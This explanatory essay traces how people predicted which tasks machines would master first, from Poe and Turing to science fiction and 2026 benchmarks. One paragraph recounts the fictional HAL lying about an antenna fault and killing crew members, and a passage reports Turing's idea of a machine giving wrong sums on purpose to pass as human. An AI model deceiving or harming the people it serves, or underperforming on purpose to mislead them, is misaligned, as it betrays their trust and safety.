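# Why people have misjudged which tasks are hard for computers: a history of predictions about machine abilities

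## What makes a task hard for a machine?

Since the first electronic computers, scientists, novelists and economists have tried to predict which human abilities machines would match first, and they have often got the order wrong. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a typical example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, which machines could do in the 1950s, but software took until the 2010s to match people at the easy task of drawing a box round every cat in a photograph. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that machines match adults at tests and board games more easily than they match one-year-olds at seeing and moving.

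A task can be hard for a machine because nobody can state the rules for doing it, because the known rules require more operations than any computer could carry out, or because there are too few examples or signals of success for a machine to learn from. Many tasks are hard for more than one of these reasons. Each problem has a different remedy, so a forecaster who mistakes one for another will look for the wrong kind of progress.

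### Adding two numbers

The school method for adding 4,836,205,917 and 2,759,418,386 starts with the right-hand column, where 7 and 6 make 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 1 and 8 make 9 and the carried 1 makes 10, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. Every column takes the same four steps (add the two digits, add the carry, write down the last digit, pass on the new carry), so the ten columns take forty steps and give 7,595,624,303. Whoever does this needs to know only the hundred sums of two single digits and how to carry.

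There are about 10^20 pairs of numbers of this size, and the method works for all of them. That makes addition ideal for a symbolic program, one whose rules and facts people write down explicitly. The programmer doesn't even see the forty steps. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described a typical instruction for the computers of the day, "A 372, 451, 133". The machine added the numbers in memory boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. Each box could hold a ten-digit number, so the programmer needed only one line for the whole addition.

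### Finding a cat

A black-and-white photograph a thousand dots wide and a thousand high reaches the computer as a million numbers, each giving the brightness of one dot, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The program has to decide from these numbers whether the photograph shows a cat.

The person writing the rules has only those numbers to start from. Brightness usually changes sharply at the outline of an object, so a first rule might mark an edge wherever two neighbouring dots differ by more than 40. That takes about two million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. But a tabby's stripes also produce edges, as do the weave of the sofa and the shadow of the window frame, while a grey cat on a grey cushion produces hardly any. A threshold lower than 40 would pick up more of the unwanted edges, and a higher one would miss more of the cat's outline.

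Even if the program finds the outline, it still needs rules that describe the animal. The computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li recalled in a 2015 talk, *How we're teaching computers to understand pictures*, that her field used to define a cat by a round face, a chubby body, two pointy ears and a long tail. That description no longer fits when the cat curls up or hides behind something. Changing the rules to fix this creates new errors. If one visible ear is enough, the program also accepts foxes, small dogs and the corner of an envelope. If the program requires whiskers, which lecture slides from the University of Central Florida suggest describing as nearly horizontal lines, it rejects a cat with its head tilted. Rules can't rely on particular pixels either, because all the pixels change when the camera moves, according to slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision.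 Recognizing dogs then requires another set of rules.

It is also impossible to list every picture that contains a cat, because the number of possible pictures of this size is about 2.4 million digits long. Addition has too many possible inputs to list as well, but it can be done one column at a time, and every column needs only the same hundred sums. Nobody has found a similar way to divide a photograph of a cat into parts that can each be looked up in a short list.

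For decades, computers had trouble sorting pictures into categories because programmers could not state the rule for doing it, even though almost everyone can apply it. Knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules is called tacit knowledge. Speed is not the obstacle, as programs now take about a millisecond to sort each picture, according to a University of Washington lecture by Krishna (2026).

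### Too many possibilities

Chess has the opposite trouble. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can follow them by search: try every legal move, then every reply, then every answer to the reply, on to the end of the game, and work backwards from the wins. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs of moves make a typical game, and 1,000 multiplied by itself forty times is 10^120. Shannon worked out that a machine checking one line of play every millionth of a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (That was cautious. The division comes to about 10^106.)

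This multiplication of possibilities with each further step is called the combinatorial explosion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), a survey of AI for the British research council that funded much of the work, singled out the failure to account for this explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Faster machines help only a little. On Shannon's figures, a computer a thousand times faster can look ahead by just one more pair of chess moves. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey completed in 1960, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky concluded that a full search of chess would take impossibly long even if all the particles in the galaxy were organised into one parallel computer.

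Shannon proposed reducing the search by having the program stop after a few moves and score the position it has reached, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for factors such as freedom of movement. The program then chooses the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's strongest reply. The score is a rule of thumb and is sometimes wrong, but a program can beat an opponent without playing perfectly. The size of a search therefore doesn't by itself show that machines will fail at a task, because a computer may be able to do the task well even if no computer could ever do it perfectly.

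### Learning from examples

A neural network can recognize a cat without anyone having written a rule for doing so. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. In the simplest version, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. For the cat, the network takes in the million brightness values and outputs a single number, which the programmer reads as "cat" if it is close to 1.

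At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. To train the program, the programmer feeds in a photograph whose correct answer is known, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with many photographs. This procedure depends on small changes in the weights causing small changes in the output. Units that are either on or off don't meet that condition, because a tiny change in a weight can flip one of them and disrupt all the units that depend on it. A textbook chapter, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes the usual solution, which is to replace the sudden step with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. Lighthill, writing in 1972, thought that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but with smooth units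 a 74-line program reads handwritten digits with over 96% accuracy.

A program learns to recognise cats from labelled examples, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like. Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled pictures, including more than 62,000 of cats. Stanford Engineering's article *Fei-Fei Li* reports that almost 50,000 workers spent two and a half years cleaning and labelling the pictures. Programs trained this way can't reliably recognise things missing from their examples. In a 2015 talk, Li showed a program describing a boy with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat, and explained that a program that has not seen a toothbrush will make that mistake. Some kinds of work provide few examples to learn from. Erdil expects a shortage of data to hold back the automation of senior management in particular, whereas software engineers have published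 a vast amount of code that programs can learn from.

Besides learning from examples, a machine can learn by trying things and keeping what works, provided it can tell when it is getting closer to a solution. Often it cannot. For example, a combination lock with twenty dials stays shut even when nineteen are correct, just as it does when none are. Minsky called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after flat-topped hills. Most small changes make no difference to the result and a few make a huge one, so a learner that proceeds by small improvements has little to guide it.

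### Closed and open tasks

Addition and chess are closed tasks, with fixed rules and a clear test of success. Shannon picked chess partly for that reason. Closed tasks can still be very hard, as the combinatorial explosion shows, but checking whether a machine has succeeded is usually easy.

Running a household is an open task because nobody can list in advance all the facts that will matter (a guest's allergy, a burst pipe, a child who has stopped eating lunch), and two sensible people may disagree about whether the week went well. Early researchers often turned open tasks into closed ones by simplifying the machine's surroundings. Lighthill describes robots that dealt only with coloured blocks on a table top, and success there was weak evidence that a robot could work in a kitchen.

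The difference still showed up in 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests AI systems on 108 everyday and professional computer tasks. In one task, an expense claim, the system has to read messy receipts, recover the employee's details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the job, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 is a language model, a neural network that is trained to continue text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. In June 2026 it completed 20.6% of the new tasks, compared with 83.5% of an earlier set of short, self-contained ones.

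Openness explains only part of the difficulty. Length also matters, since the median new task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the median old one. The new tasks are also not fully open, because someone had to write a scoring scheme for each. Still, the failures were the kind that openness would produce. The systems handled individual clicks and commands well, but they lost track of constraints, missed new information that arrived midway, and guessed when they should have asked.

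### Difficulty for people and for machines

People who call a task hard may mean that it takes a long time, that it takes long training, or that few people succeed at it. A task can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a security check for websites in which visitors pick out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. The task is trivial by time and success rate but not by training, since Li estimates that a child of three has already seen hundreds of millions of images. Erdil suggests that people judge difficulty mostly by comparing themselves with others, so a task that nearly everyone does about equally well looks easy, however much training it takes.

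The difficulty of a task can differ greatly between people and machines. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people with three AI models on 100 puzzles of five kinds. It measured difficulty by the time people took and by the amount of text the models generated while reasoning. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

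Within a single kind of puzzle, though, the ones that were harder for people were generally harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). With all the puzzles pooled, the correlation turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Human difficulty was therefore a fair guide to which of two mazes would be harder for a model, but not to whether mazes would be harder for it than sums. Difficulty was measured in seconds for people and in words for models, which leaves some doubt, but that difference alone can't easily explain a change of sign.

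Tasks that are hard for people are sometimes hard for machines too. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on six cognitive tasks, found that tasks harder for people tended to be harder for the models, though there was mostly little agreement on which items within a task were harder. This is nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found, so the result evidently depends a lot on which tasks are chosen. On videos that test a grasp of physical events, *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 between human and machine difficulty, which leaves about 86% of the variation in machine difficulty unexplained.

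Experimental economists have long used addition as a mentally demanding task, but *Artificial Effort* (2026) finds it among the tasks that language models do most easily. The models have more trouble counting the zeros in a large grid, which is supposedly less demanding. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tests of AI systems, warns that some work that would take a person days is not hard for these systems, while an interactive text menu can stall them completely.

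### Order errors and date errors

A forecast about machine abilities can be wrong about when machines will first do each task (a date error) or about which task they will do first (an order error). Suppose, as an invented example, that machines first read typed letters aloud in 1995 and first folded laundry in 2000. A forecaster who had predicted laundry in 1996 and letters in 1999 would have missed each date by only four years, but would have made an order error by putting laundry first. Another who had predicted letters in 1965 and laundry in 1970 would have made only a date error, since both dates were thirty years too early but the order was right.

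A forecaster who gets a date wrong may have misjudged budgets, the price of computers or how long governments would wait for results, while understanding the tasks perfectly well. Getting the order of tasks wrong more often points to a mistake about the tasks themselves, such as thinking that a task only needs more computing power when nobody knows the rules for doing it. A predicted date can be checked once it passes, while a ranking of two tasks can be checked as soon as machines master either one, even if the other takes another fifty years. Anyone who ranks two tasks by tossing a coin is right half the time, so one correct pair proves little. A ranking of ten tasks is a much better test because it contains 45 pairs.

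Whether a task is hard for a machine depends partly on how accurate the machine has to be. Elson and colleagues designed Asirra, a test that asked users to tell cats from dogs in twelve photographs, and expected it to hold unless machine vision made a major advance. A year later, the cryptographer Philippe Golle trained a program on examples of the photographs. He reported in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* that it told cats from dogs 82.7% of the time, which was enough to get all twelve right in about one attempt in ten. A program that mislabels about one photograph in six is not much use to an animal shelter sorting its pictures, but that accuracy is enough for someone breaking into a website with software that can keep trying all night.

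## What did science fiction expect machines to find easy and hard?

The robots in famous old science fiction stories walk, see and chat without effort, but there is little evidence that the writers expected machines to find arithmetic hard. The genre has a reputation for getting machine abilities backwards, and expecting machines to manage conversation before arithmetic would have been a large order error. However, the evidence about arithmetic consists of a few books of tables and the slide rules that starship crews use for sums. No machine in the stories below is bad at arithmetic, though one breaks down.

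### Robots that talk and charm

In Edward Page Mitchell's *The Ablest Man In The World* (1879), a Swiss watchmaker named Rapperschwyll studies the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage and builds a better one. He reasons that cause and effect obey laws as fixed as those of arithmetic, so a machine should be able to work out conclusions from facts just as Babbage's worked out figures from other figures. His machine does this without error, and he puts it into the skull of an eleven-year-old boy who has never seen, heard, spoken or thought. Some twenty years later the boy is Baron Savitch. He can't handle Kentucky whiskey, but he speaks excellent English in a charming voice, outwits the diplomats of Europe, has a fortune of forty million roubles and is close to stealing another man's fiancée.

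Mitchell starts with arithmetic, which cogwheels could already do, and argues that a machine could also reason. He assumes the other abilities would follow. The boy has his own eyes and muscles, but he had never seen anything and had done little more than rock in a chair and knead his fingers. Mitchell doesn't explain how a reasoning machine would learn to see a face or flirt in a foreign language.

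The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in which a factory makes robots from artificial living matter. A robot typist called Sulla takes the manager's dictation, reads it back, advises a visitor about the falling barometer and writes letters in four languages. Other robots lay bricks and sweep streets. In David Wyllie's translation (Čapek, 2010), the manager explains that people do many things, such as playing the violin, that are not needed for "weaving or calculating". The inventor left those things out of the robots. Calculating is therefore one of the manager's two examples of robot work, and robots also staff the firm's accounts department.

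In the 1923 English version of Čapek's play, the robots have no sense of taste, so the human managers cook their own lunch. The robots never laugh, and they keep working until a whistle blows. They feel almost no pain, so a robot will put its hand into a machine and break a finger. One of the scientists is trying to give them pain nerves to protect them from damage. Čapek had noticed that moving about safely takes more than strength and intelligence, which most later writers did not notice.

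Isaac Asimov's story "Robbie" (1940) has a robot nursemaid that sees, plays and understands what a small girl tells it, but cannot speak. It is odd for understanding to come before speech, since a gramophone can play a sentence without understanding it. E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816) had reversed that order. *Computers in Fiction*, a historical survey (Franklin, 2000), describes the story's automaton, Olympia, who dances perfectly but answers everything her lover says with "Oh, Oh!" In both stories, speech is harder for the machine than movement, and arithmetic is not an issue.

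HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no body, but it talks easily with the crew, plays chess and reads lips. In *The computer in science fiction*, Kurland recounts how HAL reports a false fault in the antenna, kills the astronaut who goes out to look, and cuts off the life support of three more who are asleep. Franklin attributes this to a conflict between HAL's logic and a lie in its programming. This is a failure of trust or sanity, while HAL's eyesight and conversation work well throughout.

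Franklin judges that the robots in the magazines typically "leapfrogged directly to artificial intelligence". His model for them is Tik-Tok, the copper man of L. Frank Baum's Oz books, who thinks, speaks and acts, and according to Kurland needs only an occasional winding. So science fiction mostly deserves its reputation for treating seeing, moving and talking as easy for machines.

### A dictation machine and a slide rule

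The strongest support on arithmetic comes from Asimov's *Second Foundation* (1953), the third book in a series about the fall and recovery of a galactic empire. *Future Reckoning*, an article by James for slide-rule enthusiasts, describes the book's devices. A schoolgirl, Arcadia Darell, dictates a history report to a Transcriber, which turns her speech into text, though she has some trouble with it. Scientists of the same civilisation calculate with an Analytical Rule, which Asimov calls a distant relation of the slide rule, "as a skyscraper is to a shack". Another device, the Prime Radiant, is a small cube that responds to brain waves and projects pages of equations, with four centuries of corrections in different colours. People search a three-dimensional map of the galaxy with protractors and rulers.

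A slide rule is a pair of rulers on which the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, you slide the 1 on one ruler up to the 2 on the other and read off the number opposite the 3, which is 6. This works because it adds the two lengths, and log 2 + log 3 = 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778, which is the logarithm of 6. You read the answer by eye, so you get only about three digits, and you have to work out the decimal point yourself.

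Asimov's far future has a machine for the hard task, turning speech into text, but a slide rule for the easy one, multiplication. Children learn the rules of multiplication, but nobody can state the rules by which a listener picks words out of a stream of sound, any more than the rules for finding a cat in a photograph. Real computers were doing arithmetic routinely by the time the novel came out. The programs James names as real equivalents of Arcadia's Transcriber, Dragon, Siri and Alexa, came much later, though he thinks they are better than the Transcriber.

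### Why the slide rule is there

Asimov may have thought machines would be bad at arithmetic, or he may not have thought of computers and simply given his characters a much better version of the tool scientists used in his day. *Second Foundation* alone doesn't show which, but his other work helps. A writer who thought machines were bad at arithmetic would presumably show one failing at it, or have a character explain why people must do the calculating. One who just hadn't thought of computers would start putting them in stories once they were in the news.

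Asimov did start using computers in his fiction. In *Technology's Other Storytellers*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2011) notes that computers are unknown in the Foundation stories as magazines first printed them between 1942 and 1950, even though the characters have nuclear reactors the size of walnuts. When the first stories became a book in 1951, Haigh adds, Asimov wrote a new opening chapter in which the hero, Hari Seldon, owns a kind of programmable calculator small enough to wear at the waist. James describes its worn keys and glowing red symbols. *Second Foundation* came out as a book two years later and still included the Analytical Rule.

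In a separate series of stories, Asimov had already put a few "thinking machines" in charge of the economy. From 1955 he wrote about Multivac, a giant computer that eventually rules the world. So he is unlikely to have doubted that machines could multiply. Even the Analytical Rule is evidence against the idea, since it is a calculating instrument and evidently a superb one. James's own explanation is that writers of the period went only one step beyond the devices they knew. Asimov knew slide rules well enough to publish a manual on them in 1965.

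Robert Heinlein, a former naval officer who also championed the slide rule, is a less clear case. In *Starman Jones* (1953), the navigators of a starship depend on a circular slide rule and six books of tables, and James quotes a later writer who calls the technology "woefully backward". In "Space Jockey" (1947), "computer" is the job title of Shorty Weinstein, a man who works out orbits with some help from a giant machine called Mable. Haigh says that Heinlein left routine flight paths to highly skilled humans.

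But Heinlein can't have overlooked calculating machines, because he had put one in charge of an economy eleven years before his astrogators appeared with their tables. In his novel *Beyond This Horizon* (1942), a "huge integrating accumulator" takes in a record of every transaction in North and South America and adjusts subsidies and allowances to keep production and consumption in balance. Kurland quotes a character's warning that smashing it would bring panics, booms and perhaps even war.

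Writers probably gave this work to people for the sake of the plot, not because they had a low opinion of machines or failed to think of them. According to James, the six books drive the story of *Starman Jones* to its conclusion and its young hero to adulthood, and a computer that did everything by itself would leave the boy with nothing to do. Arthur C. Clarke solved the same problem in "Into the Comet" (1960) by having the ship's room-sized computer fail. The crew needs about a hundred thousand separate calculations to save the ship, and a reporter teaches them to share the work out on abacuses. Clarke's computer is a million times faster than people working by hand, so one second of its work would take a person eleven and a half days without sleep.

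### Calculation as the machine's proper work

Other writers assumed that machines would do arithmetic. Franklin reports that Jules Verne, in a manuscript of 1863, imagined banks with calculating machines like huge pianos. Asimov went further in "The Feeling of Power" (1958), set in a society so dependent on computers that nobody remembers how to do basic arithmetic or even write numerals. A worker, Myron Aum, studies a computer's circuits and works out how to do sums with pen and paper, which his astonished superiors call "graphitics". The joke depends on readers taking it for granted that machines do the sums. Some readers now remember the genre that way too. An online discussion, *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math*, opens by complaining that most portrayals of artificial intelligence assume it will multiply five-digit numbers instantly.

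Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) comes closest to what happened. Each home has a "logic", with a screen and a keyboard, that does mathematics, keeps the books, gives the weather forecast and connects video calls. Logics get their facts from "tanks", large buildings full of stored information. People type their questions, and nobody expects a logic to walk or to look round the room. The trouble starts when one logic, Joe, develops a mind of its own. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* calls the story startlingly prophetic with hindsight. Leinster treats bookkeeping and looking things up as routine for a machine, and initiative as a freak event.

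The clearest early ranking of tasks comes from "Maelzel's Chess-Player", an essay Edgar Allan Poe wrote in April 1836 about the Turk, a figure seated at a cabinet that had toured Europe and America playing chess. According to History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, Poe had seen the Turk in Richmond a few weeks earlier and wanted to show, correctly, that a person was working it from inside. His argument, which Project Gutenberg prints in full, starts from Babbage's calculating machine.

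Poe argued that arithmetic and algebra are "fixed and determinate". Given the data, each step must follow from the one before until the answer is reached, so he found it easy to imagine wheels going through the same steps. In chess, no move necessarily follows from the one before, the uncertainty grows as the game goes on, and different onlookers would advise different moves. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, an opponent with free will would keep disrupting them. Poe concluded that a mind must control the chess-playing Turk, and thought he had something like a mathematical proof.

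Most of Poe's argument fails because, although the rules of chess leave the player a choice of moves, a procedure for making that choice, such as Shannon's scoring of positions, can be as determinate as long division. The program treats the opponent's reply as new data and starts again from there. History of Information takes Poe to be asking for a machine that could use the result of one step to decide what to do next, which programmers call conditional branching. Babbage included that feature in his design for the Analytical Engine.

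Poe was right that machines would find arithmetic easier than chess, which they mastered much later. But Franklin says he plagiarised his proof from Robert Willis, a British inventor who had argued in 1820 that adapting to the changing circumstances of a game was "the province of the intellect alone". Poe also argued that a true machine would win every game, whereas the Turk sometimes lost. He didn't allow for a machine that plays well but makes mistakes, as chess programs turned out to do.

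Babbage thought that machines might even discover perfect play at chess, according to a recollection printed in *Harper's Weekly* in 1873, soon after his death, and quoted in American Heritage's *Foreseeing the Computer* (1998). He had seen that chess was open to calculation, although Shannon's figures show that a full search of the game is hopeless. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1909), a chess-playing machine murders its inventor after losing a game.

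### Skull-sized brains and building-sized computers

Robots and computers in the same magazines differed greatly in size. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that the ready acceptance of a powerful skull-sized brain, as in Mitchell's story, "contrasts oddly" with the habit of imagining advanced computers as big as buildings or even planets. Franklin also finds two somewhat contradictory pictures in the 1940s and 1950s, one of crowds of robots with mechanical brains in their heads and the other of a single immense machine of panels, switches and vacuum tubes, sitting by itself. Asimov used both, giving his robots compact "positronic" brains and placing his computer Multivac, which ran on vacuum tubes, deep underground.

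Taken literally, those sizes are an order error, because they imply that seeing, walking and following a conversation take less machinery than keeping a city's accounts. They are better evidence for the common view of science fiction than the slide rules in its stories, because these writers had thought of computers and still made them huge.

But it isn't clear that anyone ever compared the two kinds of machine. A robot had to fit through a door, and its brain had to fit in its head. The giant computers are usually explained as copies of the real ones of the 1940s, which filled rooms. That explains Multivac, but some of the giants appeared before ENIAC, the first widely publicised electronic computer, was unveiled in February 1946. Heinlein's accumulator, which worked by cams and levers, dates from 1942, and A. E. van Vogt's building-sized Games Machine from 1945. Kurland quotes a 1944 story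 by Paul MacNamara with an adding machine more than five storeys high that looks at first glance like an oversized newspaper press. These writers seem to have scaled up the office and factory machinery they already knew, in which bigger machines did more work.

Science fiction writers often misjudged how small and cheap computers would become. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that they mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor, and mentions a John Wyndham book in which people still keep programs on punched cards in 2044. Haigh quotes the critic John Clute, who thought that writers had "almost deliberately, ignored the transistor". In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), one computer, Mike, runs the telephones, air, water, sewage and payrolls of a lunar city in 2075. Heinlein was wrong about the size and price of computers, but he did expect them to handle tasks like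 payroll easily.

### How much a few stories can show

The discussion so far has drawn mostly on eight works: Mitchell's story, *R.U.R.*, "Robbie", *Second Foundation*, "A Logic Named Joe", *Starman Jones*, "The Feeling of Power" and *2001*. None of them has a machine that is bad at arithmetic. Even if the eight had been chosen at random, such machines could still appear in as many as 31% of all stories in the genre, because at that share a sample of eight would include none about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

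These stories are not a random sample. They are famous, often because later readers found them uncannily right or comically wrong. James says he picked stories involving calculating devices that he could easily find, by three authors he had loved as a boy, so slide rules are bound to be common in his collection. He mentions a website listing over 1,300 works of mathematical fiction, and many more stories about large computers. Haigh points out that writers of the period tended to have trained in science or engineering, so they were unusually likely to own a slide rule. A proper test would take a random sample of stories from each decade and record what every machine does easily, does badly or leaves to people. Franklin, Haigh and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction instead choose examples to illustrate a history.

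### Whether fiction is prediction

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Prediction*, the most widespread false belief about science fiction is that it is a literature of prediction. Writers usually describe what could happen, often as a warning. The novelist Brian Aldiss, whom Haigh quotes, dismissed the idea that science fiction predicts the future as part of the genre's "gaudy misleading label". On this view, Asimov didn't get the order of inventions wrong in *Second Foundation*, because he never forecast that dictation machines would come before computers. James explains the novel's dictation machine, the Transcriber, as a lively way for Asimov to have a schoolgirl remind readers of the plot.

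It is still fair to judge the writers partly on their predictions. Haigh shows that two of the most powerful magazine editors, Hugo Gernsback in the 1920s and John W. Campbell from the late 1930s, promoted the genre as a guide to the future, and that some authors prided themselves on their foresight. Fans kept track of the predictions that came true. Army intelligence officers visited Campbell in 1944 because a story he had printed resembled secret work on the atomic bomb. But the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the early writers' predictions about computers "ridiculously askew", and blames their fascination with the dramatic possibilities of robots.

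A story can be better evidence of what readers would accept than of what its author expected. The novelist Gwyneth Jones, also quoted by Haigh, argues that an imagined future has to stay close to what most people at the time consider likely, or nobody will think it any good. Writers therefore had to explain whatever readers might find implausible. In 1942, Haigh notes, Asimov had to explain carefully how his starships could jump between the stars. But he relied largely on the word "positronic" to explain robots that could mind a child.

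## What did the founders of artificial intelligence expect, and what happened?

Researchers who wanted to build thinking machines had to decide which abilities to work on first, and several of them wrote down what they expected, often with dates. Most of the dates were far too early. Their predictions about the order in which machines would gain abilities were much better, since both Alan Turing in 1948 and Herbert Simon in 1960 expected machines to reason before they could see and move about as people do. The clearest errors about the order came from people who thought chess would take longer than it did.

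### Turing's list of 1948

Turing, the mathematician who worked out the principle of the general-purpose computer in 1936, later wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who reprinted it in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), calls it in effect the first manifesto of AI. In it Turing considered building a whole artificial person, with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but much too slow. He also thought the machine would be immense and would have to roam the countryside to learn anything, seriously endangering ordinary citizens.

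So Turing proposed starting with a "brain" that had more or less no body, and listed five fields that might suit it: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics. He thought games and cryptography were the best choices because they need little contact with the outside world. Translation came next, along with mathematics that didn't use many diagrams. Learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but he thought it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

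Turing's ranking has proved largely correct, since machines played championship chess decades before they could hold a fluent conversation. His reason for it now seems weaker, because language models learned to converse from written text without being able to move or, at first, to see.

### Why arithmetic would give a machine away

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine in another room and has to decide which is which. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks the respondent to add 34957 to 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

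The correct sum is 105721. The witness's hundreds digit is 6 instead of 7, which is what you get by forgetting to add the carried 1 to 9 and 7. Turing doesn't mention the mistake or say whether this witness is the person or the machine, but it is the kind of mistake a person makes.

Later in the paper, Turing explains why a machine might also make a mistake in arithmetic. Critics had claimed that machines can't make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by setting it sums and noticing its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose. He also remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Turing evidently assumed that any machine able to hold a conversation could also add. This was reasonable because the computers of 1950 were built to do arithmetic, and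 a conversation program would run on them. Decades later, language models could hold a conversation but made mistakes in arithmetic.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory, about 125 megabytes, in 2000, but no program could yet play that well. Language models passed the mark in the 2020s, more than twenty years late, using thousands of times as much memory.

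### Programs for logic, calculus and algebra

Most early researchers began with tasks that need no body, as Turing had suggested. In 1956 Allen Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw used a program called Logic Theorist to work on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One theorem in the book is that if a statement p implies its own falsehood, then p is false. In symbols this is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

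Logic Theorist started from a handful of axioms, including (A or A) → A. Putting ¬p in place of A gives (¬p or ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "p → q" as shorthand for "¬p or q", so "¬p or ¬p" can be rewritten as "p → ¬p", which gives the theorem. When the program couldn't get a theorem from an axiom or earlier theorem in this way, it worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. *Allen Newell*, from *This Could Be Important*, describes such methods, known as heuristics, as rules of thumb taken from the way people solve problems. Heuristics shorten a search but sometimes miss the answer.

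The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems its designers gave it, according to *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's attack on the whole field. Dreyfus adds that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in under five minutes. So even in logic, copying how people reason was not the best method.

James Slagle's program SAINT, his 1961 doctoral project at MIT, solved integration problems from calculus, which require finding a formula whose rate of change is a given formula. SAINT first checked the problem against a table of 26 standard forms. If none matched, it applied steps that are always safe, such as splitting a sum into its parts, and only then tried steps that might not help, such as replacing part of the formula with a single letter. For example, replacing x² with u in ∫x·e^(x²) dx gives du = 2x dx, so the problem becomes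 ½∫e^u du. The integral of e^u is standard, and the answer is ½e^(x²) plus a constant. Slagle gave SAINT 54 questions from MIT's first-year calculus exams, and it solved 52 in an average of two minutes each.

Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, another MIT doctoral project (1964), solved algebra problems written in English, which looks like a harder task. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. STUDENT found the number of customers by treating "is" as an equals sign, "twice" as multiplication by two, and so on, and taking whatever lay between these words as the name of an unknown. "The number of customers Tom gets" therefore stood for x, and x = 2 × (0.2 × 45)² = 2 × 81 = 162. The program didn't need any information about customers to solve the problem.

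The trick failed when a signal word had another meaning. Bobrow pointed out that the program would misread "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication of "the number of" by "I went to the movies".

All three programs did work that schools treat as a sign of intelligence. Their tasks were closed, meaning the problem was already written in symbols and anyone could check the answer. Their success was good evidence that machines would soon be useful at logic and calculus, but it showed little about reading, because STUDENT got its results by avoiding most of what reading involves.

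### A summer of vision

In July 1966, five years after Slagle's program, Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a short memo headed "The Summer Vision Project". He wanted several summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and he had picked the task partly because they could divide it up. His plan was a bit more modest than the legend, in which MIT gave the problem of vision to one undergraduate as a holiday job.

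The timetable was still ambitious. In July the program was to separate balls, bricks and cylinders from a plain background. In August it was to handle objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then tools and cups. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The summer workers did not reach this goal, and programs could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

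Anyone who believed Papert's timetable was wrong about the date by more than forty years. They weren't clearly wrong about the order in which computers would master tasks, because Papert did not rank vision against anything else. Simon and Newell had forecast a computer chess champion by 1967, so together the two forecasts put recognizing cups before winning the chess title, the reverse of what happened. But the forecasts came from different people in different laboratories, and nobody seems to have combined them into one list.

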